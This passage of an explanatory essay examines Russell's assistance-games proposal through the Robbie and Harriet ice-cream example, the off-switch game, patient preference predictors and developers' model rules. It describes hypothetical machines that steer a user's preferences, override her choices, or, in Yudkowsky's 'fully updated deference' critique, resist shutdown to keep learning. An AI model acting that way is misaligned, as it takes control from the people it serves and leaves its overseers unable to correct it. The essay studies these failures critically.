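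All this assumes that Robbie already knows every set of preferences Harriet might have and what would lead to each, so more accurate predictions won't remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues add that the right way to score Robbie may depend on facts that the mathematics leaves out. If the example involved opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same numbers could describe someone who hated her first performance and came to love the rest. Many people would be glad in that case that Robbie had persisted.

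Predictions that change what a person wants limit Russell's claim that uncertainty about preferences causes no particular problems. He says in chapter 9 that his three principles can handle changing preferences because they tell machines to satisfy the current preferences of current people. If "current" means whatever a person wants at each moment, the machine has a reason to change those preferences. If it means what the person wants today, the machine may keep acting on those preferences after they change.

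*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that whole societies change their values too, so a system that holds people to their past preferences will match their current values less and less. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that researchers measure how AI systems affect how people's preferences develop and set limits on that influence. Setting those limits still requires deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable.

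### Asking which changes she would accept

Russell suggests that machines could learn this from people. He rejects a rule that machines must never alter anyone's preferences, because even having a useful robot around would probably alter them. Instead, machines would learn people's **meta-preferences**, which are their preferences about how their own preferences change.

Russell wants Robbie to ask about the process that changes Harriet's preferences, not the preferences that result. If Harriet says she wishes she wanted less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, and she needs help acting on that preference. But she might think that travelling, debating moral questions or spending time alone to think would give her better preferences, without knowing what they would be. Russell calls such processes "preference-neutral" because she doesn't expect them to push her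 preferences in any particular direction.

Genuine learning has a similar property. If Harriet thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she likes durian, tasting it will move her estimate to 0 or 100 percent. But she can't expect the estimate to rise on average, because then she should already have raised it. Neutrality is therefore a reasonable sign that a process resembles learning. Russell recognises that it isn't enough by itself, since a blow to the head could also change preferences in no predictable direction, and few people would expect that to improve them.

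He also concedes that some people "may strongly disagree" that his examples are neutral, and they could have good reason. Parents in a strict religious community may expect, perhaps correctly, that a year abroad will weaken their daughter's faith. Debate may favour views that are easy to defend in words over those that rest on habit or loyalty. Requiring neutrality would also rule out some changes that people welcome, such as growing fonder of jazz through a music course that nearly always has that effect.

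Neutrality is harder to achieve when an AI system is good at predicting how experiences will change a person. Harriet may have no idea how a year abroad would change her, while Robbie knows from its records that 70 percent of people like her come home caring less about their careers. The trip is neutral from her point of view but not from Robbie's. If Robbie can choose which of ten such experiences to suggest, it can steer her preferences while offering only things she has approved. It should at least tell her how it expects each one to change her, although hearing the prediction might also influence her.

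Robbie should also ask Harriet before she travels, since people who have travelled may approve of travel because of what it did to them. But asking beforehand lets her present self refuse any experience that might change her mind. She may also never have thought about the question, in which case her answer could depend on how Robbie words it, as with the constructed preferences discussed earlier.

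Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't represent meta-preferences directly, and suggest letting people evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. Even a clear evaluation is easy to misuse. Suppose Harriet objects to being turned into a believer in conspiracy theories, and Robbie counts her objection as a one-off penalty of 1,000 points. By the thirteenth theory, her enjoyment as a believer has outweighed the penalty. If Robbie plans far enough ahead, it will convert her anyway, unless it treats her objection as a limit on what it may do rather than a penalty that her later enjoyment can outweigh.

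## Who should decide when the machine predicts better

Machines seldom predict people's tastes better than the people themselves do, but sometimes they will. There is then a simple argument that Robbie should act on its prediction whatever Harriet says:

1. An assistant should satisfy the person's preferences as far as possible.
2. In this case, Robbie predicts Harriet's preferences better than she does.
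3. So when they disagree, Robbie should follow its prediction and not her word.

The first premise is Russell's first principle, and the second is his claim about durian and DNA. Anyone who accepts both seems committed to a machine that chooses Harriet's food for her.

### Telling her first

Harriet thinks she has an even chance of liking durian, so she orders it. Robbie has seen a bad result from the genetic test and is 80 percent sure that she will hate it. By Robbie's odds, durian is worth −46 to her and vanilla is worth 1, so if Robbie keeps quiet, she loses 47 points on average.

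Instead of ignoring the order and buying vanilla, Robbie could tell her about the test. If she believes Robbie, she will order vanilla herself, and overriding her would gain nothing more. The argument leaves out this option because it is based on her order being fixed, when her order depends on what she knows.

Telling her can also lead to a better result than overriding her. She might answer that she ate durian on holiday last year and loved it, which Robbie would never learn if it silently swapped the ice creams.

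The second premise is also easy to misread, because Robbie can be more accurate than Harriet on average and still be much less reliable than usual when they disagree. Suppose each predicts only "like" or "dislike", Robbie is right about 80 percent of foods and Harriet about 70 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree about 38 percent of foods, and Robbie is right about 63 percent of those. Robbie should therefore be less confident in a prediction whenever Harriet contradicts it, unless she is only guessing, as she is with durian.

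### When she doesn't take the advice

Telling her fails if she hears the warning and orders durian anyway. Let q be the chance that she takes Robbie's advice, and let c be what it costs her to have Robbie overrule her. By Robbie's odds, telling her is worth 47q − 46 on average and overriding her is worth 1 − c, so overriding is better only if

c < 47 × (1 − q)

If Harriet takes Robbie's advice nine times in ten, overriding her is better only if being overridden harms her by less than 4.7 points. That harm includes more than brief annoyance, because if she stops trusting Robbie with her orders, she may also stop telling it what she likes, and its later predictions will get worse.

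The formula assumes that ignoring the advice reveals nothing about Harriet's tastes, but it often does. Suppose people who would like durian ignore such warnings 60 percent of the time, and people who would hate it ignore them 10 percent of the time. If Harriet insists, the chance that she would like durian rises from 20 to 60 percent, and durian is then worth 26. Robbie should now recommend it. Her insistence has to be at least about 3.4 times as likely if she would like durian as if she would hate it to change Robbie's recommendation.

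If she insists because she distrusts Robbie, her insistence is weaker evidence that she would like durian. Her distrust may still be reasonable, for instance if the company that built Robbie also sells vanilla ice cream. Robbie can show her how often she regretted ignoring its earlier warnings, or let her check its predictions on low-stakes choices first. If Robbie overrode her, she would have to rely on its accuracy without having had a chance to check it.

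Sometimes Robbie can't explain its prediction because the prediction comes from thousands of small correlations. It can still give her the odds and its past record, which is roughly what a patient gets from a doctor who knows that a drug works but not why. A made-up explanation would be worse than none, since she might believe the prediction for the wrong reasons.

Acting first is easiest to justify in an emergency. If Robbie learns, as Harriet lifts the spoon, that she has a severe durian allergy, it should knock the spoon away and explain afterwards. She presumably wants to stay alive, and the allergy is a fact about the world that she would want to know. She loses only one spoonful, and she can order more if Robbie is wrong. None of these reasons applies when Robbie merely predicts that she won't enjoy the taste.

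Harriet can also give permission in advance. Like Ulysses, she might tell Robbie not to let her order dessert after midnight, however much she asks. If she then asked for one, Robbie would have to choose between two of her instructions, and predicting which one she will later stand by could help it choose.

### Wanting to choose for yourself

People often want to choose for themselves, try things and make their own mistakes. Russell's first principle can allow for this, because he defines preferences as rankings of whole futures. A future in which Harriet picks a bad ice cream can be better, by her own ranking, than one in which Robbie picks a good one for her.

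Harriet may also be buying durian to find out whether she likes it. Even by Robbie's odds, there is a 20 percent chance that she will like it and that each later visit will be worth 97 points more to her, so she should try it if she expects to visit the shop at least four times. If Robbie overruled her first order, it would give her the wrong ice cream even though it had predicted her taste well.

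But if Harriet's autonomy counts only as one more of her preferences, she can lose her say when Robbie predicts those preferences well enough. Russell has said that a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as parents at some point stop tying a child's shoelaces. If Harriet asks Robbie to tie her shoelaces and it refuses because she would be better off doing it herself, it has overruled her for the sake of her autonomy. Robbie could also predict that she enjoys choosing less than she thinks, and start choosing for her.

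The alternative is to treat Harriet's right to decide as a limit on what Robbie may do, rather than as a number to weigh against ice cream. That seems right for choices that mainly affect her and that she understands. It means rejecting the first premise as it stands, because an assistant would sometimes have to let her get less of what she prefers. The drawback is that some people will hear a good warning, ignore it and regret it. But Robbie can still warn Harriet, so she runs this risk only when she has heard the warning and turned it down.

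### A reason to defer that shrinks

Russell's off-switch argument, described at the start, rests on the machine's uncertainty. He worked out the mathematics with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. If the person always allows plans that are good for her and stops those that are bad, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is better whenever the robot is unsure whether its plan is good or bad, because the robot learns which from her decision.

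In the ice cream example, Robbie plans to replace Harriet's durian with vanilla, which would make her 83 points better off if she would hate durian and 97 points worse off if she would like it. The table shows how much better off Robbie expects her to be if it lets her decide than if it makes the swap.

| How sure Robbie is that she would hate durian | Harriet knows her tastes | She knows them but slips 5% of the time | She has no idea and tosses a coin |
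|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +19.4 | +15.1 | −23.5 |
| 90% | +9.7 | +5.5 | −32.5 |
| 99% | +1.0 | −3.2 | −40.6 |

Even when Harriet knows her tastes perfectly, the gain from deferring to her shrinks as Robbie becomes more certain of what she wants. If she occasionally chooses wrongly, Robbie does better by overruling her once it is about 96 percent sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about what a person wants has reason to wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

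Later work kept this result but modelled people more realistically. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers people who may not always act rationally. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates a person's utilities from what she communicates. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those utilities, so the paper warns against building AI systems on models that don't represent uncertainty.

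The last column of the table describes Harriet and durian. Her uncertainty causes a problem for Russell's approach here, but in that column she decides without hearing what Robbie knows. If Robbie tells her about the test and she believes it, she will accept the vanilla, and nothing is lost by waiting for her decision.

Critics of Russell's approach are more worried about the first two columns. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the problem **fully updated deference**. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept their corrections only while they know something it doesn't. It could do better still by resisting shutdown, learning everything it can about them, and then acting on that knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that wants to fill the universe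 with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and needs people only until they have told it the colour.

Russell replied that such a machine must have started out certain that people want paperclips in some colour, and a well-designed machine would never rule out every other possibility. It would begin with weak beliefs that don't exclude the truth, act cautiously, ask permission and gradually converge on what people want. He also thought a small remaining error would be tolerable, because if the machine satisfied people's preferences 99.9 percent as well as possible, they would probably still be far better off than without it. He said that resisting shutdown in order to keep observing is a plan like any other. Unless the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

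Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It can anticipate that point and protect itself in advance. He expects that any learning rule people now know how to write would leave the machine's best guess far from what they really want. A perfect rule, if someone found one, would produce a machine that does the right thing without supervision, which is not the same as a machine that people can correct. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men mainly disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody can correct.

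In the shop, Robbie's fading reason to defer does little harm if it is 99 percent sure of its choices and right 99 percent of the time. The danger is unjustified confidence. Suppose Robbie calculates 99 percent but allows a one in ten chance that its model doesn't apply to Harriet, in which case it is equally likely to be right or wrong. Its overall confidence falls to about 94 percent, so it still defers to Harriet if she chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time. That supports Russell. But Robbie can only allow for mistakes to which it gives some probability, and it gave none to the allergy in the earlier example. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that designers will choose starting beliefs that give the truth some probability.

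*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a 2019 review by a researcher who had worked at Russell's centre, found that the book only partly dealt with this problem. The reviewer preferred a machine that estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, then takes the highest-rated one. Harriet would probably rate "tell me about the test" above "swap my ice cream without asking". Better predictions of her ratings would then make Robbie more likely to consult her. A commenter objected that a machine seeking approval has a reason to hide facts its user would rather not know.

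### Patients who cannot be asked

Doctors often have to decide whether to resuscitate or ventilate someone who is unconscious. Robbie can't take its best option, which is to tell the patient. Under the usual standard, called substituted judgment, a relative tries to decide as the patient would have. Relatives often guess wrong, and many find the responsibility very stressful.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a **patient preference predictor**. It would use large surveys to find out how people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds want doctors to treat them, then predict a patient's wishes from her demographic details. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that even such a basic predictor could be about as accurate as relatives. Critics objected that accuracy wasn't enough,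 because a prediction respects a patient's autonomy only if it rests on her own values and reasons, not on what people like her tend to want.

The same team had answered this objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model further on a patient's own material, such as emails, blog posts, health records or a long interview, so that it could estimate what that patient would want. It could also give reasons that relatives can check, such as a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke.

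Some of the critics then built the first working predictor, though not with a language model. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic details, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third used more information about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best model was right 70.6 percent of the time, which matches or beats typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

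That is a modest success. If 65 percent of people want CPR, predicting yes for everyone is right 65 percent of the time, so a model's accuracy needs to be compared with that baseline. The models also predicted survey answers, and people's views on treatment often change once they are seriously ill. Earp and colleagues hope for much better results from language models, and cite the 85 percent score of the simulated survey respondents described earlier. But those simulations matched only 69 percent of people's actual answers, no better than the Swiss models did on a different question. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports that participants agreed with an early prototype 86.7 percent of the time. If they saw its answer before giving their own, it may have influenced some of them to agree.

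A predictor as accurate as a relative can still be useful as a second opinion. Suppose each is right 70 percent of the time and they make mistakes independently. They will agree on 58 percent of patients and be right in about 84 percent of those cases. When they disagree, neither is more likely to be right, so the family and doctors have good reason to look for more evidence. In practice their mistakes probably overlap, which would make agreement less reassuring.

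Even when a predicted probability is well founded, the right decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a patient thinks that dying when she wanted CPR would be four times as bad as getting CPR she didn't want. Doctors should then withhold it only if the chance that she would refuse is above 80 percent, so a 70 percent chance favors resuscitating her.

Deciding what such a system should predict is also hard. A team that tried to build one at a university hospital wrote on a BMJ blog that they could train it on the resuscitation instructions in patients' records or on the instructions patients would have wanted, which might differ. The philosopher Schwan asks whether a predictor should aim at the choice a patient would make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the patient's values, and say that doctors shouldn't withhold drugs from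 an unconscious patient because a morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse them.

The needle example is persuasive, but it gives the predictor a very different job from its original one. A predictor that aims at a patient's deeper values can contradict what she would have said, and no survey of stated wishes can show whether it is right. Someone has to decide which of her refusals come only from fear. That judgment is unavoidable when the patient is unconscious, but if she is awake and refusing, the same reasoning would let a machine overrule her in the name of her own values.

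Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalised predictors face a dilemma. If the 1990 email exists, the family can read it and doesn't need a simulation of the man who wrote it. If he left nothing relevant, a model trained on his shopping and holiday photographs may only predict what most people want. A partial answer is that relatives may never find one email among thirty years of correspondence. But a good search tool could show them the email without predicting what he would have wanted.

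Another objection is that relatives might find it hard to argue against a number on a screen, or feel that they have to prove the machine wrong. Earp and colleagues want use of the predictor to be optional, with relatives and doctors remaining responsible for the decision. An anonymous reviewer of their article doubted that this would be enough, since families may feel obliged to use an optional tool once it is available. Earp and colleagues accept the risk and suggest starting with small, controlled studies that measure the pressure people feel to defer to the predictor. *Patient preference predictors revisited*, which looks at severe brain injuries, argues that current designs ignore the setting, the timing and the relationships involved, so they may be of little use when a decision is urgent.

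The case for using a predictor is strongest for patients who have no relative or friend to speak for them, because the alternative may be a decision that ignores what they wanted. The case is weakest for patients who left clear and recent instructions, because following the machine would mean overruling them. Most people fall between these two groups, since relatively few have written such instructions despite decades of campaigns encouraging them to.

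Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators on the 2024 proposal, suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft a person's instructions while she is well so that she can correct and approve them. This seems the best use of the technology proposed so far, because she can still say what she wants, and each correction shows how accurate the predictor is. However, she may want different things when she is ill.

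### Developers' rules for their models

The largest AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat users' decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to give users the information they need to make their own decisions. It also tells them to follow instructions from users and developers unless a request falls into a category, such as help with violence or self-harm, that calls for a refusal or a safer answer. OpenAI has revised the document several times. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on August 18, 2026, included clearer guidance on handling false or unsupported premises and on relationships with teenagers.

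OpenAI's reason for deferring to users is different from Russell's. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI gives human autonomy as a reason, and says that otherwise it would have to judge what is good for society on a very broad scale. For example, if someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI's reason for deferring still applies as a model learns more about the user.

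OpenAI adds that agents, which act on a user's behalf, may act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. They should also prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Under these rules, Robbie should tell Harriet about the genetic test and then buy the durian if she still wants it. If she were fifteen, additional protections would apply, much as the toddler in the car isn't given an off switch.

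Anthropic relies more on its models' judgment. In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, thezvi quotes the company's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which deliberately describes Claude in human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". The constitution still asks Claude to put safety first in most conflicts, which includes not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is a reason for a model to accept correction even when it feels sure, which answers part of Yudkowsky's objection if training really gives models this disposition. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people think OpenAI's approach is safer because they worry that a model with its own long-term goals could decide to evade human control for the greater good.

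These documents describe what the companies intend. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended.

The rules are also clearest when a user has given a clear instruction. If Harriet asks only for "an ice cream", Robbie has to choose the flavour, and using its prediction to pick vanilla does not overrule her. Most of a recommender's influence comes through choices like this, which the user never made and may not notice. Robbie can still leave her in charge by telling her that the shop had durian and explaining why it chose vanilla, so that she can ask for something else next time.
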